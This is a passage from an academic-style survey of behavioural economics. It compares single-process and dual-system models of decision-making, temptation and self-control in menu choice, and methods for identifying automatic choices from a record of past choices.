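The first two rows differ only in strength of preference. With the weaker preference, the shopper is slower and picks the worse option more often, although her way of choosing is the same. Konovalov and Krajbich found that people were slowest when close to indifference, in choices about risk, delay and sharing money. The second and third rows differ only in the threshold, which is how much evidence she requires before choosing. With the higher threshold, she is slower and more accurate. An observer might call her impulsive at the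 lower threshold and reflective at the higher one, although nothing else about her has changed.

Choices alone are not enough to fit the model, because they depend on v and a only through their product. The first and last rows both give 88%, but the person in the last row takes four times as long, so response times distinguish the two. Even with both kinds of data, doubling v, a and s together leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so researchers fix one of the three by convention. They also have to allow for the time it takes to see the options and press a button.

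In this simple version, the chance of choosing the better option is above 50% for every threshold as long as v is positive. Hurrying can bring the shopper's choices closer to 50/50 but can never make her prefer the cake. If she usually takes cake in a hurry and salad otherwise, the model needs something more, and the smallest addition is a tally that starts closer to cake. If v is 0.5 and the tally starts 0.3 on the cake's side of zero, she takes the salad 29% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 83% of the time with a threshold of 2. A single process can therefore produce both the hurried preference for cake and the unhurried preference for salad. A dual-system theorist can answer that the head start is System 1 under another name, and some theorists have built diffusion models that contain two processes.

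### How noise becomes bias

In the drift-diffusion model, noise scatters choices around the better option. A group of economists that includes Michael Woodford argues that noise also pushes judgements in a consistent direction, because a sensible person does not take a noisy impression at face value. She combines it with a default, the answer she would expect before thinking about the case in hand:

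judgement = w × signal + (1 − w) × default

w = prior variance/(prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures how widely the right answers differ from case to case. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, the signal gets a weight of one half. If the noise variance rises to 3, the weight falls to one quarter.

Suppose a person judges probabilities by averaging a noisy signal with a default of 50%, and gives the signal less weight when it is noisier. If the true probability of an event is 90%, her average judgement is 70% when the signal has a weight of one half, and 60% when it has a weight of one quarter. If the true probability is 10%, the averages are 30% and 40%. This single process makes her overrate unlikely events and underrate likely ones, and the bias grows with the noise. The bias results from a method that makes her judgements more accurate overall.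 With a noise variance of 3, relying on the signal alone gives an average squared error of 3, and mixing in the default reduces it to 0.75.

*Cognitive uncertainty* illustrates the default with a remark by Barack Obama. Intelligence officers had put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at anywhere from 30% to 95%, and Obama called it a coin flip. Enke and Graeber read "50:50" in such cases as a way of saying "I don't know".

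Noise cannot be observed directly, so to test the idea, Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how unsure they were of their own decisions. In one experiment, 500 people stated the sure amount they considered as good as a lottery paying, for example, $20 with a given probability, and then how certain they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of that amount. Another 500 people estimated the probability that a coloured ball had come from one bag rather than another, and reported how certain they were of being within one percentage point of the best estimate. People expressed some doubt about 83% of the lottery valuations and 93% of the estimates. Those who were less certain also tended to give more varied answers when they faced the same problem twice, which suggests that stated doubt reflects noise.

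Among people who reported no uncertainty, the median valuation of a lottery showed essentially no distortion of probabilities. On average, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised their valuation by 0.73% of the prize, compared with only about 0.40% at an uncertainty of 50%. In the task with the bags, the response to the true probability fell from 0.71 to about 0.50. Forecasts of the stock market followed the same pattern, so one mechanism fitted three kinds of judgement that economists had usually explained separately.

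These are correlations, and careless people might be both unsure and insensitive. Enke and Graeber therefore made the problems harder, for instance by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. This increased reported uncertainty by 45% for lotteries and 48% for the bags, and answers moved further towards the middle. A theory in which people have a fixed tendency to distort probabilities doesn't predict that, but Kahneman's account does, because awkward arithmetic is a standard example of a task that System 2 does badly or not at all.

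The default is the weakest part of the theory. Enke and Graeber do not explain where it comes from. They estimated it at close to 50% for beliefs and about 40% for lotteries, and experiments meant to shift it by increasing the number of possible outcomes gave mixed results. They also describe it as the decision a person would make without any deliberation. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026), who draw on the model, describe people who struggle to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and lean on a "mental default". A dual-system theorist would recognise this as a quick answer followed by a partial correction.

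Enke and Graeber point out that their equation could also describe a person who deliberates with probability w and follows the resulting signal, and otherwise answers at random around the default. The average answer is the same. Masatlioglu and Vu's two-system model is similar, with System 2 in control some of the time. We therefore cannot tell from average judgements whether a person always blends two sources or switches between them.

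Noise may also account for some of the impatience that two-self models were built to explain. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber argue that people who are unsure how to value a delay treat different delays as more alike than they are. Someone who treats a one-month wait almost like a six-month wait will demand a lot of money to wait the month. An observer would conclude that she is strongly tempted by immediate money, when she may only be unsure how to value the delay.

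### Attitudes to risk where there is no risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the difficulty of valuing a gamble from the feelings it arouses. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while its "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, in this example $22.50 for certain. In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors in random order.

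Prospect theory predicts a fourfold pattern in the lotteries. People overvalue small chances of gains and undervalue large ones, and they do the opposite with losses. Oprea found this pattern, and it was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, which involve no risk. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was 80% as strong in the mirrors. People who strayed further from the correct value in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Of the participants, 82% showed the pattern in the mirrors, and only 14% showed it solely in the lotteries, as a theory of risk preferences would require.

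If that is right, it is awkward for Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model, in which an emotional reaction to risk makes people misweigh probabilities, because a guaranteed sum of money gives people little to fear or hope for. It is less awkward for Kahneman's account, in which people often replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone who values a mirror by its typical box is doing that, as Hsee's participants seem to have done when they valued dinnerware by the typical piece.

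Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) criticised this result in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Those participants chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Banki and colleagues concluded that many participants had not understood how the mirrors paid.

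Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules, with feedback after each mistake, and that mistakes fell sharply as people worked through them. He also objected to the critics' use of medians. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and errors in valuing mirrors and lotteries were still correlated.

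Both descriptions can be true. If half of a group values a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median shows no bias but the mean does. Oprea's claim that the pattern can arise without risk still holds after this exchange. The claim that the two versions give nearly equal results looks less secure. The people who understood the instructions best valued mirrors correctly more often than they valued lotteries at their average payoff, so risk itself seems to matter to them.

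### One model under two instructions

Forst and Glöckner tested the single-process account more directly by comparing intuitive and deliberate decisions. In each of 60 rounds, 128 participants used the opinions of four experts, whose past accuracy they could see, to judge which of two stocks was better. One group was told to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to take their time and reflect. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice on average and made the statistically best choice 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the deliberating group.

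Forst and Glöckner then asked which model best fitted each person's choices, decision times and confidence together. Their single-process model was a parallel constraint-satisfaction network with a node for each expert and each stock. A favourable opinion raises a stock's activation and an unfavourable one lowers it, and the opinions of more accurate experts have more effect. The two stock nodes inhibit each other. Activation also flows back to the experts, so those who support the leading stock gain influence. The cycle repeats until the network settles. The number of cycles predicts how long the person takes to decide, and the final difference in activation between the stocks predicts their confidence.

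The rival models were step-by-step rules. A person might follow the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks, count opinions equally, or weight each opinion by the expert's accuracy and add them up. If deliberation is a different kind of process, more people should use these rules when told to reflect.

The network model fitted 59% of participants best, weighted adding 28% and the simpler rules 13%. The mix did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.288). The network also predicted decision times and confidence better in the deliberating group. If deliberating had brought in a separate rule-based process, those predictions should have been worse. People took longer when the experts' opinions pointed less clearly to one stock, although there were always four opinions. Someone adding up weighted opinions one by one should have taken the same time every round.

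The evidence for "no difference" is weaker than the evidence for the model's fit. Weighted adding best fitted 24% of the intuitive group and 33% of the deliberating group, a difference in the direction a two-process theory predicts. Forst and Glöckner chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized shift, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also warn against concluding that the same process underlies intuition and deliberation in general. They tested one kind of instruction on a task that shows all the information at once, and a task that forces people to work in sequence might produce a different result. An earlier eye-tracking study suggests that the instruction matters too, because people told to deliberate mostly just double-checked, whereas people told to calculate weighted sums looked at the information differently.

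### What one process still has to explain

The single-process accounts do not yet form one theory. The drift-diffusion model, the noise model and the network were built for different tasks, and they sometimes conflict. If instructions to deliberate merely raised the threshold in an evidence-accumulation model, confidence should normally have changed too, but Forst and Glöckner found no difference in average confidence. However, they did not include such models in their comparison, so their results do not rule these models out.

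Each account also needs something to set the threshold, default or rule that the process uses. In Forst and Glöckner's theory, deliberation checks and adjusts the information that the automatic process works on. Evans and Stanovich could reply that this is their own theory, in which Type 1 processing supplies an answer and Type 2 reasoning may intervene. The remaining disagreement is whether deliberation has its own way of reaching a choice or only changes the inputs and settings of a process that is always running. This question is narrower than whether people have two minds and, unlike that one, can be tested with data. If deliberation only changes the settings, one model should fit fast and slow choices once those settings are allowed to vary. The test is informative only if theorists say in advance which settings may change. Otherwise a single-process account can be made to fit any result,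 which is the complaint its defenders make about two-system models.

These accounts explain a general drift towards the middle more easily than they explain particular errors. On the bat-and-ball problem, wrong answers cluster on 10 cents. Noise around the correct answer would scatter them, and nothing in the noise model makes 10 cents the default. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could say that subtracting $1 from $1.10 is an easy rule that people use instead of a harder one, but they would then need to know the strength of each rule before seeing the answers.

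Temptation raises a similar difficulty. A person whose choices are merely noisy might pay to shorten a menu, because a shorter menu has fewer options she could pick by mistake. But she would pay as much to remove a dull option as to remove a cake, if she were equally likely to pick either by mistake. Dual-system theorists expect people to pay more to remove the cake.

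## Can choices of menus tell costly self-control from giving in?

A shopper could pay to keep a tempting cake off the menu for either of two reasons. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may expect to resist the cake but want to avoid the effort. In Strotz's older model, she expects to eat it, because her later self chooses whatever is most tempting.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, uses a smoking ban to show why the difference matters for policy. In both models, a ban helps smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting temptation takes effort, the ban also helps former smokers who would not have relapsed, a benefit missed by counting only the cigarettes prevented. A tax works by changing what people buy, so it does little for people who already resist.

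If the shopper knows exactly how tempting each food will be, her ranking of menus shows which model fits. Suppose fruit has a commitment utility u of 6 and a temptation utility v of 0, and cake has a u of 2 and a v of 3. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a menu is worth the largest u + v on it minus the largest v. The menu with both foods is therefore worth 6 − 3 = 3, between fruit alone (6) and cake alone (2). In Strotz's model she eats the cake, so the menu with both is worth 2, the same as cake alone. If she strictly prefers the menu with both to cake alone, Strotz's model does not fit her.

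### A temptation of uncertain strength

This test fails if a person who sometimes gives in doesn't know in advance when she will. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study a random Strotz model, in which the later self's tastes are random and a menu is worth the average u of what she will end up eating. The uncertainty is plausible, and it also removes an odd feature of Strotz's original model, in which the menu's value would jump from 2 to 6 if the cake's v fell from just above the fruit's to just below it. With random tastes, the chance of giving in changes gradually, and so does the menu's value.

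Dekel and Lipman's first theorem states that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a random Strotz model. To construct that model, suppose that at the moment of choice the shopper takes the option with the highest

w = v + A × u

where A is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When A is near 0, her craving decides almost everything. When A is near 1, her considered view counts for about as much as it does in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Fruit scores 6A and cake scores 3 + 2A, so she takes the fruit only if A is above 3/4, which happens one time in four. The menu is worth 6/4 + 3(2)/4 = 3, exactly as before.

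One of the two shoppers eats fruit every time and loses 3 to the effort of resisting. The other eats cake three times in four and loses 4 each time she does, so she also loses 3 on average.

The proof tracks the highest score on the menu as A rises. At A = 0 the cake has the highest score, 3, which rises by 2 per unit of A to 4.5 at A = 3/4. From there fruit has the highest score, which rises by 6 per unit of A to 6 at A = 1. At every point, the highest score rises at a rate equal to the u of the food she would choose there. The total rise is therefore the average u of her choices, which is the menu's value in the random Strotz model. The total rise is also the highest score at A = 1, which is the largest u + v, minus the highest score at A = 0, which is the largest v. That is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. Dekel and Lipman (2009) took this step from auction theory in their slides for an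 earlier version, *Costly Self Control vs. Overwhelming Temptation*. In auction theory, the same reasoning gives a bidder's expected profit from her chances of winning at lower valuations.

The argument works for menus of any size. For example, the menu could also include a biscuit with a u of 5 and a v of 2. In the self-control model, the biscuit has the highest u + v, so she takes it and the menu is worth 7 − 3 = 4. In the random model, she takes the cake when A is below 1/3 and the biscuit otherwise, so the menu is worth 2/3 + 10/3 = 4. The biscuit is a compromise that raises the menu's value by the same amount for both shoppers.

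### What the ranking of menus can settle

A ranking of menus can still rule out some models. Dekel and Lipman's second theorem shows that a random Strotz model ranks menus the same way as some version of Gul and Pesendorfer's model with a random v exactly when the strength of temptation varies smoothly enough. A model in which a cue takes over with a fixed probability does not meet this condition. Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode resembles such a model, with a probability that depends on past drug use.

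Suppose the fruit improves and its u rises from 6 to 8. In the self-control model, the menu is then worth 8 − 3 = 5. In the smooth random model, the shopper takes the fruit whenever A is above 1/2, so the menu is also worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5. If instead a hot mode made her eat cake three times in four however good the fruit was, the menu would be worth 8/4 + 3(2)/4 = 3.5. Menu choices could therefore reveal such a hot mode, but they would not distinguish a person who gives in less often when the stakes are higher from one who always resists at a cost.

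Dekel and Lipman's third theorem shows that if a random Strotz model fits a person's ranking of menus, only one does, apart from changes of scale. An economist who assumes such a model can therefore infer from the ranking how often the person will give in. In the example, the person must eat fruit exactly 25% of the time.

The self-control model makes less definite predictions if temptation can be random. Suppose that half the time the v of fruit is 0 and the v of cake is 6, and the other half of the time fruit has a v of 6 and cake a v of 8. In the first case the shopper takes the cake, and the menu is worth 8 − 6 = 2. In the second she takes the fruit, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. The average is 3, as in the original model, and every other menu also keeps its value, but she now eats fruit half the time instead of always. Dividing the temptation into more cases gives infinitely many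 such models, some with a share of fruit arbitrarily close to 25%. None goes below 25%, because a random Strotz model predicts at least as much giving in as any self-control model with the same ranking of menus.

Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, shows that an earlier stage of choice would distinguish these versions. Suppose the shopper will learn how tempting the cake is before she has to choose between a sandwich worth 3 and the menu with both foods. If temptation is always the same, she gains nothing by waiting and can expect 3. If the menu will be worth 2 half the time and 4 the other half, she can take the sandwich whenever the menu is worth 2, so she can expect 3.5. The amount she would pay to decide later therefore identifies the probabilities. Stovall notes, however, that results like Dekel and Lipman's would still apply. If some uncertainty remains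 until she is standing in front of the cake, her choices will again not show whether she gives in or resists.

Dekel and Lipman extend the equivalence to a version of Fudenberg and Levine's two-self model in which a more tempting top temptation on the menu raises the unit cost of resisting. This version also has a random Strotz form, but the range of A depends on the menu. If a sundae on the menu doubles the unit cost from 1 to 2, A lies between 0 and 1/2 instead of between 0 and 1. Fruit needed an A above 3/4 to beat cake, so the person now never chooses it. So even where menu choices show that the cost of control is convex, they don't show whether the person exercises costly self-control or gives in.

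### Adding the choice of food

The shopper's choices of food alone can't distinguish the models. If she eats fruit one time in four, she may have a random later self or a random cost of resisting, or she may feel no temptation and simply prefer cake on most days. Dekel and Lipman's fifth theorem shows that choices of menus and choices from them can together tell the models apart. If a random Strotz person and a random self-control person rank single foods alike and make the same choices from every menu, the self-control person must want commitment more, because she gives in just as often and also bears the cost of resisting when she doesn't.

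An experimenter could test this by recording how often the shopper takes each food from the menu, then letting the shopper choose between the menu and a lottery that gives her the same foods with the same frequencies, without her having to choose. A random Strotz person is indifferent between the two because she cares only about what she eats, while a person with self-control costs prefers the lottery. The self-control shopper in the example always eats fruit, so her lottery is fruit for certain, which is worth 6 to her, while the menu is worth 3.

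Economists seldom have both kinds of data, because people who prefer a restricted menu usually get it, and nobody sees what they would have done without it. To avoid this problem, Toussaert recruited 120 people at New York University and asked each to write down a strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter acted surprised on reading it. For up to an hour, participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and enter the latest number whenever a prompt appeared. There were five prompts, each worth $2, but anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four.

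Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. They were more likely to receive a menu they ranked higher, but everyone had at least a 50% chance of receiving the free choice, whatever their ranking. Toussaert could therefore observe people who faced the temptation even though they had asked to avoid it. She also asked participants how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a higher-ranked menu.

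The most common ranking, given by 36% of participants, put no access first, the free choice second and the guaranteed story last. Random ranking would have produced it 8% of the time. When Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the person would pay for it, the share fell to 23%. Only 2.5% gave the ranking that Strotz's model without uncertainty implies, in which having the choice is no better than being guaranteed the story.

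Dekel and Lipman's first theorem implies that the most common ranking could come from either costly resistance or occasionally giving in. The later choices are strong evidence for resistance. Of the 43 people with this ranking, 27 were later free to choose whether to read the story, and only one read it. A quarter of the other participants who had the choice read it. Toussaert concluded that random indulgence could explain the ranking only if people expected to give in very rarely. That is reasonable, though with 27 people the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. She also observed each person only once, so the data don't show how often any individual would give in.

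Another test is how much people would pay for commitment. Someone who fears giving in should pay more the more likely she thinks she is to do so, whereas someone who dislikes resisting should pay more the more the story tempts her. Among the 43, those who expressed some interest in the story would pay 20 cents on average to remove the choice, and those who expressed none would pay 7 cents. People who were unsure they would resist paid no more than people who were confident, and when Toussaert took interest in the story into account, the confident ones paid slightly more, if anything.

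Some of the evidence is less favourable. Only 25 of the 43 would pay anything to remove the choice, and 20 said they had no real interest in the story, so it is doubtful that it tempted them much. Toussaert also estimated how much money each person could expect to lose by giving in. On average, this was close to what they would pay to remove the choice, as the random account implies, but the two amounts were almost unrelated across individuals.

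There were signs that resisting had a cost. Of the people with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with the choice. Part of this difference could reflect who received which menu, since people who ranked no access first were more likely to get it and tended to perform better. After Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap was still about 19 percentage points but only marginally significant. If having the story available distracts people, they could want to remove it to earn more. This distraction is a cost of resisting temptation, but a person with one process and limited attention would also bear it. The experiment therefore supports Gul and Pesendorfer's single decision-maker over a later self that takes control at random, but it does not rule out Fudenberg and Levine's two selves, which produce the same formula when costs are linear.

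### When people misjudge themselves

The fifth theorem distinguishes the models only if people correctly anticipate what they will do. Without this assumption, choices of menus and of foods can fit either model. Suppose the self-control shopper expects to resist every time and therefore values the menu at 3. If the temptation is stronger than she expected and she eats cake three times in four, her choices are the same as those of a random Strotz person who correctly predicts her own behaviour. Similarly, a random Strotz person who expects to eat cake three times in four, but never does, makes the same choices as someone using costly self-control.

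Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, works out what an experimenter can still learn. The experimenter finds the lottery between fruit and cake that the shopper values as much as the menu. In the example, this lottery gives a 25% chance of fruit, because 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. The experimenter then compares that 25% with how often the shopper actually takes the fruit.

| How often she takes fruit | What her choices show |
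|---|---|
| Exactly as often as the threshold | She fits a random Strotz model with correct expectations |
| Less often than the threshold | She is overoptimistic in either model |
| More often than a threshold above zero | She either has self-control costs or is too pessimistic |
| Sometimes, although her threshold is zero | She is too pessimistic in either model |

Overoptimism about willpower is thus easier to establish than costly self-control. The cost of resisting temptation can only make a person want more commitment, so it can't explain why someone wanted too little. But it can explain almost any case of wanting too much, so an experimenter who finds one has to work out whether the person wanted to avoid the effort of resisting or underrated her own willpower.

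Toussaert also asked people what they expected. Paying people to predict their own behaviour would give them a reason to make the prediction come true, so she paid them to guess what someone with the same ranking would do. Of the 43 people with the most common ranking, 42 guessed that such a person would not read the story, so it is unlikely that they asked for commitment because they wrongly expected to give in. Predictions were less accurate in the whole group, where about a quarter of people acted against their own forecast, with errors in both directions.

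Outside a two-hour laboratory session, misjudgement may be much more common. Le Yaouanq offered people on an online labour platform $0.40 for each of ten days on which they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, they chose between keeping this offer for one randomly selected day and various fixed chances of receiving the money without logging in. Their choices implied that they expected to remember 82% to 86% of the time, but they remembered 58% of the time. Of the 171 participants, 56% were too optimistic, 15% were too pessimistic and 29% were accurate. All but one of the accurate participants either logged in every day or never did.

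Some of those classed as overoptimistic may have judged the odds correctly. A person who expects either to remember every day or to forget entirely will make a prediction that is far off in both cases, even if she has the odds right. Le Yaouanq allowed for this and still rejected any share of overoptimistic people below 47%. Forgetting a website is different from giving in to a cake, so that figure is weak evidence of how often people misjudge their self-control. It does show that people can make large errors about their own behaviour over a few days, and assuming such errors would undermine the fifth theorem.

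Le Yaouanq's comparison can mislead because people sometimes have good reasons to keep their options open. Suppose that on four days in five the shopper values fruit at 6 and cake at 2, but gives in to cake half the time. On the fifth day she has been running, so she rightly values cake at 6 and fruit at 2, and eats cake. She eats fruit on 40% of days overall, and knows it. A menu offering both is worth 4.4 to her on average, compared with 5.2 for fruit alone and 2.8 for cake alone. A lottery between fruit alone and cake alone would have to give her fruit 67% of the time to be worth as much as the menu. An experimenter who didn't know about the running would compare 67% with 40% and conclude that she overrates her willpower, although her forecast is correct. In Toussaert's experiment, about a third of participants ranked the free choice first, so a taste for flexibility was common even there.

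A similar ambiguity arises when someone pays for a gym membership and never uses it. Le Yaouanq treats this as a mistaken forecast. Igor Kopylov has modelled people who know that they won't choose the worthy option and still like having it available. If the gym member is like this, the membership is worth its price to them, and a better forecast would not change their decision to buy it.

*Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* defines naivety by a comparison like the one with the lottery. A naive person would rather keep the menu than commit to the pattern of choices she actually makes from it. This definition doesn't depend on a formula for how she decides. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) extend their model of naivety to cases where it diminishes over time. If people learn about themselves, observing them repeatedly could help distinguish a mistaken forecast,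 which should fade with experience, from a dislike of resisting cake, which need not.

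## Can past choices show which ones were automatic?

A long record of one person's choices might also help identify habits. Someone who buys the same cake every week may like it best, or may have stopped looking at the other cakes. *Dual Decision Processes* (Cerigioni 2019, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) offers a model in which people sometimes repeat old choices without thinking, and a method for finding those choices in the record. Economists could then set these aside and infer the person's preferences from the rest.

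### Repeating a choice or thinking again

The model has two selves. The automatic self compares the present situation with every past one, using a similarity function σ that gives each pair of situations a number from 0 to 1. If the similarity to some past situation is above a threshold α, and the option the person chose then is available now, she chooses it again. Otherwise the deliberate self picks the best option according to a fixed ranking.

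A person with a high α automatically repeats a past choice only when two situations are almost identical. Cerigioni interprets α as reflecting how hard a person finds it to think, so people who find it easy have a high α. He assumes that people in the same society largely share σ but differ in α. They may all agree that an Italian restaurant is more like a French one than a Chinese one, but only some will find the Italian and French ones similar enough to order their usual dish.

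An economist has to decide what counts as the situation, such as the set of options, their attributes or the way a shop displays them. In Cerigioni's main example it is the set of options, and similarity is the number of options that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If a shop replaces one of ten snacks, the old and new shelves share nine of the eleven snacks that appear on either, so their similarity is 0.82.

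Gradual change can therefore lead this person to choose badly. Suppose her α is 0.55 and she takes the best snack on her first visit. If the shop then replaces the other nine snacks one at a time with snacks better than hers, each shelf is very similar to the last, and she keeps buying what has become the worst snack in the shop. If the shop had replaced all nine overnight, the similarity would have been 1/19, or about 0.05, and she would have thought about her choice again.

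### Sorting a record of eight choices

Cerigioni illustrates the method with ten options, numbered from 1, the person's favourite, to 10, her least favourite. Her α is 0.55. An economist sees her menus and choices and knows how to measure similarity, but doesn't know her ranking or her α.

A choice's familiarity is the highest similarity between its period and any past period whose choice is available again. Its match is the highest similarity between its period and any past period in which she made the same choice. She chooses automatically whenever familiarity is above α. The match must then be above α too, because she is repeating her choice from a past period whose similarity is above α.

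| Period | Menu | Choice | Familiarity | Match | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Deliberate |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Automatic |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | Deliberate |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Deliberate |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Deliberate |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Automatic |
| 7 | 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Deliberate |
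| 8 | 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Automatic |

In periods 1, 3 and 4 she made choices she had never made before, so they cannot be repetitions and must be deliberate. She deliberated in period 3 even though its familiarity was 0.43, so α is at least 0.43. In period 5 she chose 1 again, but the match is only 0.40, which is below that limit, so this choice was deliberate too. The familiarity of period 5 raises the lower limit for α to 0.5. The match in period 7 is 0.5, which is not above the new limit, so period 7 is also deliberate.

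Contradictions between choices can be used to identify the automatic ones. In period 2 she took 3 when 1 was available, and in period 3 she took 1 when 3 was available. Deliberate choices never contradict each other, so at least one of these was automatic, and that must include the more familiar one, period 2. Periods 2 and 6 also contradict each other and are equally familiar, so both are automatic. In period 6 she was copying a period with a similarity of at most 0.60, so α is below 0.6. Period 8 has a familiarity of 0.60, so it must be automatic too. The method has sorted all eight choices correctly and placed α between 0.5 and 0.6.

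The deliberate choices show that she likes 1 better than 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, likes 3 better than 4, 5 and 6, and likes 2 better than 4, 7 and 8. Cerigioni's working paper also includes a preference for 1 over 2, but the record doesn't show this, because the two were available together only in periods 2 and 6, when she was choosing automatically.

The method cannot always classify every choice. If someone takes cake from the same shelf every week, her choices are always consistent, so the method can identify only the first as deliberate and leaves the rest unclassified. She may keep taking it because she loves cake or out of habit. Response times might help distinguish the two, if repeating a choice out of habit takes less time than making one deliberately.

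### What would refute the model

Choices form a cycle when they contradict one another, either directly, as in periods 2 and 3, or through a chain of several choices. Cerigioni's axiom, Link-Consistency, rules out cycles among the choices sorted as deliberate, which are those the method can trace back to a choice never made before. He proves that, given the similarity function, a record satisfies the axiom exactly when some ranking and some α would produce it.

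Two visits to a shop are enough to violate the axiom. A shopper chooses cake over fruit on her first visit, then fruit over cake on her second. Each choice is new, so the model counts both as deliberate, and they contradict each other whatever similarity function it uses. Being refutable by such a simple observation is an attractive feature in a theory of two selves, but people make choices like these all the time, because they want a change or are hungrier than last week.

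Passing the test is weak evidence of two selves, because a person with one stable ranking who deliberates every time never contradicts herself and so passes too. Cerigioni also notes that his account resembles theories of limited attention, in which people analyse a situation only if it is new enough. A single-process theorist could describe the same choices as those of one decision-maker who puts in more effort when something has changed.

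### How the sorting can go wrong

If the model is false in some respect, the choices may violate the axiom, which lets the economist see that something is wrong. But the choices may also satisfy the axiom even though the method misidentifies which ones were automatic. Cerigioni's example can be altered to show both cases.

Suppose that in period 5 the shopper deliberates but slips and takes 3 instead of 1. This choice contradicts the one in period 3 and has the higher familiarity of the two, so the method classifies it as automatic. Its match is 0.5, which puts α below 0.5. The method then classifies period 7, with a familiarity of 0.5, as automatic too, although nothing about that period has changed. The economist concludes that α is between 0.43 and 0.5, but it is actually 0.55. Link-Consistency still holds, so the economist cannot detect the mistake from the record. Since people often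 give different answers to the same question, slips like this must be common.

The method also assumes that automatic choices are always repetitions. Many theorists would count impulses as automatic too, such as grabbing an unfamiliar chocolate bar at the till. If the shopper took 7 on impulse in period 4, the choice would be new, so the method would classify it as deliberate, implying that she prefers 7 to 2. No later choice in the record would contradict this. Such choices would be common in Masatlioglu and Vu's model, where System 1 chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to each option's pull.

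Cerigioni defends the assumption by interpreting repetition broadly. People might copy choices they remember their parents, siblings or friends making. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it harder to sort automatic choices from deliberate ones. A choice that is new for a shopper may be one her mother made for years, so the economist would need the mother's record as well.

Even for one person, the record has to start with their first choice. Suppose the economist's data begin in period 2. The choices of 3 in period 2 and 1 in period 3 then both look new. They contradict each other, so the economist rejects the model, although the shopper is following it exactly. Supermarket loyalty-card data rarely begin with a customer's first visit to a shop.

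The economist may also judge similarity differently from the shopper. If she goes by the look of the display and he counts shared products, a shop that changes half its snacks but keeps the display will feel familiar to her and look new to him. He may then conclude from her usual purchase that she considered the new snacks and rejected them. Cerigioni shows that the economist can manage with partial knowledge of similarity, such as knowing that a shelf stays more like the old one after a small change in one price than after a large change in every price. But with fewer comparisons, the method may leave more choices unsorted.

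He also proposes estimating similarity from a large population. The economist would look at people who have chosen an option once and now face it in another situation, alongside options they have never chosen. If more of them choose it again than prefer it to the alternatives, the extra people are repeating their past choice rather than following their preferences. The larger this excess, the more similar the two situations are. The economist must already know how preferences are distributed in the population, so the method would help only to work out which person has which preferences.

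Finally, the method assumes that the threshold α is the same in every period it compares. Cerigioni acknowledges that he keeps the cost of thinking fixed for simplicity. But a shopper's threshold might be lower when she is tired. She might then repeat an old choice in the evening, in a less familiar setting than one in which she deliberated that morning, and the method would classify the evening choice as deliberate.

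### Prices that rise faster than they fall

Cerigioni applies the method only in theory, not to anyone's actual choices. His application concerns a pattern that Sam Peltzman documented in 2000. In about two thirds of markets, firms raise prices when their costs rise but tend not to cut them when costs fall.

In the model, two firms sell the same product over two periods, and shoppers judge similarity by prices. If prices rise, shoppers can no longer afford what they bought before, so they have to think again. If prices fall slightly, they can still afford it, and those with low thresholds buy it again without noticing the change. A firm that undercuts its rival therefore wins only the customers who notice, which may not be worth the lower price. If costs fall a lot, a firm can cut its price enough for most customers to notice, and the asymmetry between price rises and price cuts may disappear.

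This fits Peltzman's finding that the asymmetry occurs when cost changes are not particularly large. Cerigioni argues that the main rival theories each fail to explain part of this pattern. Those in which consumers search less after seeing high prices predict the asymmetry for cost changes of any size, and those in which people ignore small price changes predict that they ignore rises as well as falls. But the pattern was known before he built his model, and price data can't show whether any particular customer was choosing automatically.

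### Deliberate choices as a guide to welfare

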